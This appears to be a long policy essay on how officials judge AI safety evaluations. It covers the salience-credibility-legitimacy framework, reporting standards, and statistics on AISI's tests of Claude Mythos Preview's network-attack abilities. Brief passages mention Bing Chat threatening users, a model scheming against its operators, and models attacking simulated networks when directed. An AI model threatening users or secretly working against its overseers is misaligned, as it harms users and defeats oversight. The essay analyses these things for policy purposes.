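Scientists may be wrong, however, about what makes their work credible to officials. McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, surveyed Dutch decision-makers about 14 local policy experiments on climate adaptation, mostly about water. They emailed 510 councillors and heads of policy departments, and 164 replied. Of these, 96 had heard of the experiment in their area and 74 completed enough of the survey to count. These 74 answered 21 questions about the three properties on a scale from 1 to 5.

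In some experiments, experts worked apart from policy-makers and presented their results at the end. Others were open collaborations between officials, researchers and local people. In the rest, policy-makers and their allies promoted an approach they had already chosen. McFadgen and Huitema expected the expert-run experiments to score highest for credibility and the promotional ones to score lowest.

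| Design of the experiment | Respondents | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts working apart | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Open collaboration | 15 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Promotion of a chosen approach | 35 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The isolated experts scored lowest on all three properties, including credibility, where their gap from the open collaborations was statistically significant. These officials did not find experts more credible for keeping their distance from politics. The sample was small, though, and only three of the experiments were open collaborations. The three scores also tended to rise and fall together, perhaps partly because people who liked an experiment rated it well on every question. McFadgen and Huitema measured opinions and did not track whether anyone used the results. About two in five of those who replied had never heard of the experiment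 in their area, so its salience, credibility and legitimacy could not have influenced them.

### Ambiguous terms and invisible thresholds

Heink and colleagues objected in 2015 that the framework's terms are ambiguous, and later uses of the framework support the objection. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a study of expert advice in global health, restates the three properties as "quality, relevance, and legitimacy". Quality sounds like a feature of the advice itself, whereas Cash and colleagues meant credibility in the eyes of a reader. Jebeile counts ease of understanding as part of salience, though the original definition does not clearly include it.

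The original definitions of credibility and legitimacy also overlap. Cash and colleagues write that people find information less credible when they think interests rather than science determined the results, but legitimacy also requires an unbiased process. If a regulator suspects that a developer chose easy tests for its own model, the report loses both credibility and legitimacy, and it would be hard to say which loss led the regulator to set it aside. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Repeating the tests independently might restore credibility, while a complaint that affected people had no say calls for a different process.

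The claim that information must reach a threshold on each property is harder to defend, because it fits any outcome unless someone measures the thresholds beforehand. If a decision-maker ignores a report, one can always conclude that some property fell short, and if the decision-maker acts, that all three were sufficient.

*Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016) examined what makes research on ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature, influence decisions. Legitimacy mattered most, and credibility did not significantly predict impact. This finding does not test the framework's claim that credibility is indispensable, because a defender could reconcile either result with it. If credibility had predicted impact, the defender could have cited that as support. Since it did not, the defender can reply, perhaps correctly, that all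 the studies were credible enough for further differences in credibility to make no difference.

A proper test of whether salience, credibility and legitimacy lead to action would ask readers to judge these properties before they decide, set the thresholds in advance and then record who acts. The Belfer Center's count of visible responses to AI evaluations covers only the last step.

### Power, interests and what officials say they want

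The framework can lead evaluators to look for the cause of neglect in their own work, but sometimes readers neglect an evaluation because they would lose money or votes by acting on it. Such readers can also adjust their judgements of salience, credibility and legitimacy to fit that motive. Cash and colleagues themselves quote an observation that opponents of an assessment's implications will point to uncertainty and disagreement to question its credibility. In that case, the doubts about credibility result from a decision already made.

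The Dutch survey also supports this. Respondents whose organisation had initiated an experiment rated it significantly higher on all three properties, and those whose organisation had paid for it rated it as more credible. They may have known the work better or been defending it. McFadgen and Huitema also cite earlier research on American social experiments in which political reasons took precedence over the experimental evidence. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, Oliver and Pearce accept that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy determine whether people use evidence, but add that beliefs and values shape which problems people see and which evidence they consider relevant.

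Power also affects whose judgement counts. Before cod stocks collapsed off Newfoundland and Labrador, the official assessments used catch data from offshore fleets, whose operators maintained that the stock was healthy, but had no comparable way to include inshore fishermen's reports of declining catches. The inshore fishermen considered the process unfair but could not block it, and Canada's fisheries department opened it to more people only later. Information can fall below the threshold for one audience and still guide official policy if that audience has little power. Readers of an AI evaluation also have unequal power. A developer that rejects a finding can leave its model as it is, while people who live near a possible target can only complain.

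Cash and colleagues could answer that they never proposed a complete theory of politics, and that their organisational advice addresses part of this problem. They recommend intermediary bodies that are accountable to both researchers and decision-makers, so that neither group can ignore the other. While such bodies might have helped the inshore fishermen, they would do little about a company that understands and believes a finding but prefers the revenue.

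Dunn and Laing (2017) criticise the framework on different grounds. For *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, they conducted more than seventy interviews with policy-makers about urban water. CRELE is a common abbreviation for the framework, with "relevance" in place of salience. Dunn and Laing argue that the framework mainly reflects the concerns of scientists, and they propose applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead.

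Two of these four, timing and fit with a decision-maker's circumstances, are already in the original framework, where Cash and colleagues count them as part of salience. Accessibility is closer to an addition, though Jebeile's version of salience covers some of it. More importantly, the new list has no obvious place for credibility or legitimacy. This may be because officials take sound methods for granted and mention only what they find lacking. They may also care less about fairness than the people affected by their decisions do.

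*What use is CRELE?* (2017), a reply to Dunn and Laing, concedes that the framework has flaws and ambiguities but argues that interviews like theirs should not be the only basis for judging it. It also argues that their proposed replacement carries dangers, and that the older framework at least points to appropriate priorities for the use of evidence. This changes the question from what makes officials use information to what should make them use it. A short, timely and readable summary in which a developer declares its own model safe could do well on the replacement's criteria. The older framework also covers whether anyone has reason to believe the summary and who had a say in it.

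In *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, Cash and Belloy (2020) consider four newer pressures on the model: interactions between local and global problems, demands for equity, rapid change in digital technology, and a "post-truth" climate. They conclude that "tentative explorations suggest" the model is still useful. This is a modest claim, given that Cash helped originate the framework, and it doesn't settle the problem of measuring thresholds. The post-truth climate is the hardest of the four pressures to fit into the model. If two audiences trust opposite sources, an endorsement that makes a report credible to one may discredit it with the other, and no balance will satisfy both.

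### Similar vocabulary in AI policy

The nearest AI counterpart to the framework of salience, credibility and legitimacy uses two of these three words with different meanings. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has many ways of generating evidence and some ways of synthesising it, but no established process through which scientists reach agreement on policy questions. (The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI after Bommasani wrote the paper.) Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this task, beginning with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates and surveys.

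Bommasani defines legitimacy and credibility without citing Cash and colleagues. A consensus process is legitimate, in Bommasani's sense, if its participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. The consensus is credible if it comes from a legitimate process, rests on evidence and reflects expert agreement without outside coercion. This definition of legitimacy covers fairness among experts, while Cash and colleagues also include fairness to the people a decision affects. A conference open to every AI researcher could therefore satisfy Bommasani's definition and still seem illegitimate to hospital patients, or to people in countries with few AI researchers. Bommasani also makes legitimacy a condition of credibility, which rules out by definition some of the trade-offs that Cash and colleagues describe.

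Salience guides Bommasani's choice of topics, though it is not one of the named criteria. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which methods those are. They also disagree about whether the amount of computation used in training is a good enough sign of risk to decide which models a law should cover. Someone has to apply such rules even without agreement, so a consensus on either question would be immediately useful.

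Bommasani's model is the IPCC, whose current procedures partly address the early complaint about developing countries. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the panel's officers choose authors for their expertise and to balance geography and gender. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto any change that misstates the consensus. This process involves the report's users without giving them control of the findings.

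Copying the IPCC would have drawbacks. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC reports favour expected outcomes with numerical estimates, where agreement is easiest, and may downplay extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about those extreme risks, which are also the main subject of frontier evaluations. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but in Cash and colleagues' terms, success depends on whether regulators and the public agree.

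Speed is another difficulty. The IPCC produces a full assessment about every five years, but an AI consensus that took even one year might describe models that developers had already replaced. NeurIPS would probably have to be less thorough than the IPCC for its report to be useful.

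## Credibility: how a reader who cannot check a test decides whether to believe it

A consensus report from NeurIPS would help officials mainly because most of them cannot judge an AI test themselves. They have to rely on what they can see, such as who ran the test, how openly the testers worked, and whether anyone else got the same result.

### Credible reports and valid tests

Credibility depends on the reader, while validity concerns a test and the claim made from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from the Stanford University institute HAI, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. A test can therefore be called valid only in relation to a specific claim. A model's accuracy at arithmetic supports the claim that people can use it as a calculator, but gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent.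 Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers ask what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Often the two don't match. For example, people regularly cite GPQA, a respected benchmark of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, in support of inflated claims about "reasoning".

Safety evaluations usually support claims about whether a model can help cause serious harm, but evaluators test the model on a safer stand-in task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that connect the two. A low score is evidence of safety only if the evaluators have thought of every route to the harm and drawn out the model's full ability, and if success at the stand-in is necessary for success at the dangerous task. To treat a high score as evidence of danger, evaluators must show that a model that succeeds at the stand-in could also succeed at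 the dangerous task. A benchmark can therefore provide good evidence of safety when a model scores low but poor evidence of danger when it scores high. For example, a model that fails basic virology questions is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through laboratory work, but one that passes may not be able to either.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the concern is misuse by people. They see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, because it might find a way to cause harm that doesn't require the skill the evaluators tested.

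Readers sometimes believe invalid results. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and regulators accepted the results until the deception came out in 2015. Merck obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years, and doctors who prescribed it had no obvious reason to distrust a large drug company's figures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites both cases as a warning to AI developers.

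Readers can also disbelieve a sound claim. When Anthropic restricted Mythos to roughly 50 companies in April 2026, some critics dismissed the decision as a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. They had reason to be suspicious, because a developer can gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful. But outside tests supported much of what the company had said about the model's hacking ability. AISI found a clear improvement over earlier models, and the security firm XBOW, which had ten experts examine Mythos, called it "a major advance". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined cybersecurity results into a single index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

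### What readers look at when they cannot check the test

Philosophers use the term "novice/expert problem" for a layperson's difficulty in knowing which expert to trust. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: how well each argues, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges (including those who award credentials) think of them, signs of bias, and past record. One objection is that a novice needs a good deal of expertise to apply these criteria well. A novice can count how many people agree, but needs some knowledge of the field to tell which of them are experts and whether a past success was difficult.

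Readers of AI evaluations rely heavily on who took part. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who design, write or study evaluations for *Audit Cards*, and several said that people judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work. Published reports give readers little other information about evaluators. Of 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, 12 gave some detail of the evaluators' expertise and only three described their background. The International AI Safety Report relies openly on the standing of its participants. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, more than 100 independent experts guided it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated them.

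An official who can't judge a virology test can still check whether the testers followed a sensible process. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, publishes its own rules, which build on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. It has also released reports independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. Such openness is uncommon. Only three of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read gave any detail on how organisations chose evaluators, what conflicts of interest they had or what their contracts said, and even those mostly described the people hired for human comparison groups. Four mentioned peer review or quality checks. Even a tester who follows every rule can choose a task that has little to do with real danger.

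Track records are hard to build in a field this young. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting the abilities of future models. AISI has since begun to build one. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute underestimated progress but published its corrections, which gives readers a reason to trust its candour more than its forecasts.

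Evaluators can also lose credibility when their warnings seem not to come true. Anton Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that companies publish alarming test results alongside new models, but the results don't affect the release. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can later say that the evaluators were wrong. Leicht would like each evaluation to lead to a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, so that people can later see who raised a false alarm. Many evaluators would be reluctant to give one, because it requires a judgement about acceptable risk as well as a measurement.

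Agreement among experts is probably the most useful sign that a test is credible, but a second opinion adds much only if it was formed partly independently. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's 4.7 months for hacking. The two organisations used different tasks, so their agreement adds some credibility. Most published AI results have no similar second result to compare with.

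### How rarely two parties report the same test

In *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues measured how rare second opinions are. Between February and April, they first interviewed 12 readers at nine organisations about what they needed. The interviewees included evaluators at companies, staff of government testing bodies and the policy head of a non-profit. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, and most lived in North America. The paper's abstract counts ten interviews and slightly fewer results than the body.

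All the policy interviewees cared about who had reported a score, especially whether it was the developer or an independent party. They also wanted plain conclusions, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. Nearly all the technical interviewees asked whether they could run a test again and get the same score. Both groups struggled to compare scores from different sources.

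Ghosh and colleagues then collected 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results included 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of them. A reader could compare scores from different parties for only the remaining 900 or so pairs.

For the 98.2% of pairs with a single reporter, that reporter was often an outside organisation rather than the developer. On safety benchmarks, only 0.8% of results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks of models acting as agents. The collection is also incomplete, and it includes thousands of obscure models that nobody had much reason to test twice. GPT-5, by contrast, had results from 19 organisations. The software that matched different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time in a manual check. Where it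 split one benchmark into two, it would have made second reports look rarer than they are.

Ghosh and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation reported a score for the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5%. For GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of the gaps may be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for how many times each organisation ran the test. Others probably come from differences in setup, which are hard to trace because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat them. For 180 pairs of model and test that both a developer and an outsider had tested, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

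### What a report must state

A reader with no second report to compare has to rely on what the first one contains. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, academia and civil society, lists what a report should contain. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Part of the report | What it should state | What a reader cannot judge without it |
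|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question, the results that would confirm or rule out the ability, and a sample question with its answer | Whether the score has anything to do with harm |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well markers agreed | Whether the score depends on the marker |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out its ability | Whether a low score reflects inability or refusal |
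| Performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether luck explains a difference |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison makes no sense | Whether the score is high |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any disagreements | Whether a different result could have changed the decision |

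Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement in its place. They also stress that STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a perfectly documented test could still be useless.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete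 conditions that would overturn its conclusions. No single test came close to meeting all 16 criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report five of 19.

These reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published almost nothing to compare.

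Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made its progress look modest. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although the human scores on one test came from a harder version. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picked one answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only the first result could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, and would have been wrong.

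STREAM concentrates on the test itself. Staufer and colleagues want reports to include an "audit card", which also covers the circumstances: who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They also want evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored the 20 earlier reports from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. No report stated when its findings would go out of date, which matters for models that developers keep changing.

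The research on reporting is also short of independent voices. Anka Reuel helped write *Audit Cards*, *Evaluation Cards* and the Stanford HAI brief. McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM and then judged the three companies by it. Readers can check their findings about the companies fairly easily against the published reports, but anyone who treats these works as separate endorsements of better reporting will count some people more than once.

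### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported the result that drew the most attention. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

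Ten attempts are too few to pin down a success rate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the result. For three successes in ten attempts, the exact method puts the lower end at about 7%, because a model with that true rate would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, because a model with that rate would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect another.

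| Result | Share of attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version; GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Hypothetical model that always failed | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Hypothetical larger test | 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

A minister may conclude from this that at least one model can now carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network without help at each step, once somebody has given it access and told it to attack. One success would have been enough to show this. The minister may also conclude that the exact success rate matters less when an attacker can retry, since even at 7%, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

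The minister cannot conclude from these results that the model succeeds 30% of the time, or that the newer version is twice as good as the older one. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, but the stronger evidence is that it finished AISI's other simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The table also shows that reassuring results can mislead, since ten straight failures would be compatible with a true success rate of almost one in three.

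More attempts would narrow the interval without making the simulation more realistic. AISI's networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. An attacker might also be unable to keep retrying on such a system. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and expected a larger allowance to improve the results. It advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control access and keep good logs, which makes sense at either end of the interval.

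The exact version of the model matters too. The earlier version of Mythos tied with GPT-5.5 at three in ten. Epoch AI thinks the existence of two versions helps explain why some people argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5.

### "It can" and "it was told to"

AISI's April report described both what Claude Mythos Preview could do and the conditions it was tested under, but readers took different messages from it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented it as a warning about a model that could carry out multi-step attacks with minimal human input. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, agreed that the model was a real step forward but said the same report had "debunked extreme fears".

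An evaluation typically finds that a model does something under certain conditions. People who were already worried take this as proof that the model can do the dangerous thing, while others point to the conditions and say the model did it because somebody told it to. Leicht calls this the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that looks like either animal, and thinks both reactions are often too quick. A dangerous ability may simply come with general progress, and the more important question may be how often the model would use it or who could get access to it. But users also tell models to do harmful things, so it is legitimate to worry about a model that needs only one bad instruction to cause harm.

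How much it matters that AISI's model was "explicitly directed" to attack depends on the danger in question. For a minister worried about criminal misuse, it is a minor detail, because a criminal would give the same instruction. More useful objections are that criminals may not be able to get the model, or that it adds little to what they can already do. For a minister worried that a model might attack systems on its own initiative, the instruction is decisive, because it means AISI's simulation provides almost no evidence either way.

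Both sides can accept that AISI ran its test properly, so a more credible evaluator would not settle their argument. Their different readings of the result also make it hard to write a rule. Leicht imagines a rule that would stop a company from releasing a model that crossed a threshold for scheming, meaning secretly working against its operators. Safety advocates would say that a model had crossed the threshold as soon as testers got it to scheme, and critics of regulation would call the test a toy example. Leicht suggests that evaluators who study loss of control should emphasize more how often models misbehave without prompting, and that those who study misuse should explain how much harm the model would add. Rules could also fix the instructions, the access and the computing budget in advance, which would leave less to argue about afterwards, though someone would still have to justify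 the choice.

Leicht concedes that this is a political wish list and may not match what evaluators can technically do. Publicity also works against it. The claim that a model "can" do something frightening makes nearly as good a headline when the model succeeds 1% of the time as when it succeeds 50% of the time, so evaluators get little credit for measuring the difference.

### How much evidence policy needs

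People who oppose early regulation of AI often ask for stronger evidence first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado argued that lawmakers should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked that risks meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

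Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a demand for strong evidence can be used to delay regulation. They argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and much of their funding comes from the industry they study. Unprecedented accidents leave no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect some risks more than others. Waiting may also keep that evidence from appearing, if a postponed law would have made companies disclose more.

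Casper and colleagues support the charge of delay with historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic steps. They set these statements beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They also note that five of the *Path* article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not list, and that a later note acknowledged this without naming them.

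The comparison is effective, but it proves less than it seems to, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the feared harm proved real. People demand evidence in much the same way when the harm is imaginary. Someone's affiliation is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. Casper and colleagues' point about biased evidence is stronger, because it holds even if everyone who asks for more evidence is sincere.

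The two sides are also partly talking about different policies. Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard before costly commitments, while Casper and colleagues mainly defend laws that would produce evidence, and offer 15 objectives for them. These views are compatible. A precaution that works is worth taking when the chance of harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. If it costs a hundredth of the damage, the chance must exceed 1%, and if it costs half, the chance must exceed 50%. Advising companies to install security updates after AISI's result therefore required very little proof, while taking a widely used model off the market would require much more.

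The harder disagreement is about what to do when nobody can estimate the chance. Casado would keep the existing rules until researchers can, which would let developers carry on in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers of high-risk systems to stop development unless independent experts judged that the assumptions behind their safety tests very probably held. They think many of those assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so their rule could halt much frontier development immediately.

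With the disclosure duties in SB 53, California has since moved closer to what Casper and colleagues recommend. But a developer could probably satisfy that law with a summary that doesn't state how many times it ran a test. An official reading such a summary couldn't work out even the wide interval that AISI's ten attempts allow.

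## Salience: a report that bears on a choice someone faces now

An official may fully believe a test result but have no decision to make that depends on it. The report then has no salience for that official, even if it gets wide press coverage.

### Famous reports and useful ones

The covert tests that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran on four AI platforms drew national coverage in November 2026. The results were anonymised, and according to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests did not support comparisons between platforms. A hospital choosing among those platforms might become warier of AI in general, but the results would not help it decide which product to buy.

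City departments in the United States are the opposite case. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up trials of small changes to the letters and emails that cities send to residents. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter and others got a simpler one, and the trial compared how many in each group paid within three months. After each trial the city received a presentation and a report a few pages long. The results would have interested few people outside city government, but a department that collects fines has to decide what its next letter will look like. Years later, 14 of 15 city contacts who described their trial's results got them right.

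A report is relevant to a choice if one of its possible results would change what the reader does. Suppose a precaution is worth taking once the chance of harm exceeds 1%. A dull report that raises an official's estimate of that chance from 0.5% to 2% affects the choice, while a frightening report that raises it from 5% to 20% does not, because the official should already have taken the precaution. The frightening report would affect the choice if the precaution were worth taking only above 10%, though journalists will probably prefer that report in either case.

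### The question, the moment, the scale and the action

To be salient to a particular reader, a report has to address the decision that reader faces and arrive while the choice is still open. A bank's head of security wants to know whether a model can break into a network like the bank's, so a score on a chemistry exam won't help. A developer can add a safeguard most cheaply before release, and a senator can make most use of a finding while a committee is still choosing the subjects of its hearings.

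A report should measure risk in terms that non-specialists understand. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Few bank directors know how hard an expert-level task is. They can more easily grasp AISI's estimate that its simulated network attack would take a human 20 hours. Plain language can leave out important conditions, though. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, first said that Mythos had completed AISI's test range in full, and later added that the range simulated a corporate network. The model had failed to finish AISI's other range.

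Finally, the reader needs an action they can take. Cash and colleagues define salience as relevance to the choices an actor faces, and a reader with no options has no choice to make. AISI ended its evaluation with advice for organisations and pointed them to Cyber Essentials, the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) scheme of basic protections.

Readers can make up for some of a report's shortcomings. A regulator's staff, for example, can explain an obscure benchmark score in terms the regulator understands. But they cannot make up for a report that arrives too late or for an official's lack of legal power.

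### RAND's advice to evaluators

The RAND Corporation tests models for biological risks and treats policymakers as its main audience. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025), a talk based on slides by Wei's colleague Ella Guest, explained how RAND tries to make its evaluations useful to policymakers.

Wei first advises evaluators to test an ability only if demonstrating it would prompt policymakers to pay attention and act. Evaluators may therefore pass over the ability that worries them most and choose one that officials already worry about, especially if an existing policy lever applies to it. Wei gives export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of levers. Evaluators can also propose a new one.

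The second is to choose a method by weighing realism against cost, which Wei pictures as a ladder. Multiple-choice benchmarks are on the bottom rung because they are cheap and unlike anything an attacker does. Above them are questions that the model answers in its own words, and then long-form tasks, in which the model must complete a chain of steps towards a complex goal with little or no help. Human uplift studies, usually randomised trials, are at the top and take the most money, time and expert labour. An evaluator climbs only as far as the decision requires. A failed benchmark may be enough, while an official considering restricting a product will probably want evidence from higher up.

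The third concerns presentation. Wei assumes that a policymaker may have about a minute for a one-page summary. The summary should connect the score to a concrete account of how harm could occur, a threshold for unacceptable risk, and a lever or safeguard the reader could use. Wei also warns about the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and nobody reacts to any single release. If an ability grew by 15% with each release, it would double in five releases, but an evaluator who compared each model only with its predecessor would report five small increases. It therefore helps to compare models with a fixed baseline as well.

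This is practitioners' advice, and Wei offers no data on whether reports written this way get used more often. Evaluators who follow the first recommendation will also keep returning to biological weapons and hacking, because officials already worry about these subjects and have a treaty for one and national agencies for the other. Governments would then learn most about the dangers they already understand, which adds to the bias Casper and colleagues described, in which researchers study what they can easily measure. RAND limits the problem somewhat by running many benchmarks on many models, which gives officials a view of the whole field.

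### Claude Mythos Preview, April to May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as part of *Project Glasswing* (2026), an initiative with companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase to secure critical software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. None of its published examples concerned a bank's own systems, but in one, Anthropic's security team got past a browser's defences so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

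On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. The Treasury did not respond to questions about the meeting and the Fed declined to comment, so the date comes from Bloomberg's sources and a law firm memo, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that the meeting had taken place.

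No independent body had published a test of Mythos at that point. Anthropic had talked to American officials about the model's hacking abilities before the announcement and had given AISI early access, so some governments may have known more than the public. As far as outsiders can tell, though, the warning to the banks relied on the developer's own claims. Acting on those claims was defensible, because asking banks to check their defences is a small demand. Anthropic was also giving up sales by withholding the model, which made its claims harder to dismiss as advertising. Canada moved almost as fast, with its central bank meeting the country's major lenders about Mythos on 10 April.

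British officials had independent results to cite. Within days of the American meeting, Narayan said AISI had found Mythos to be the most capable model for hacking it had evaluated, and added, "We've taken action based on our findings." City AM's account does not specify the action. AISI published its evaluation the same month. On 15 April the science and technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026), warning that new models were becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* confirms that the letter cited AISI's testing of Mythos. A government press notice the next day, carried in WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), also relied on that testing.

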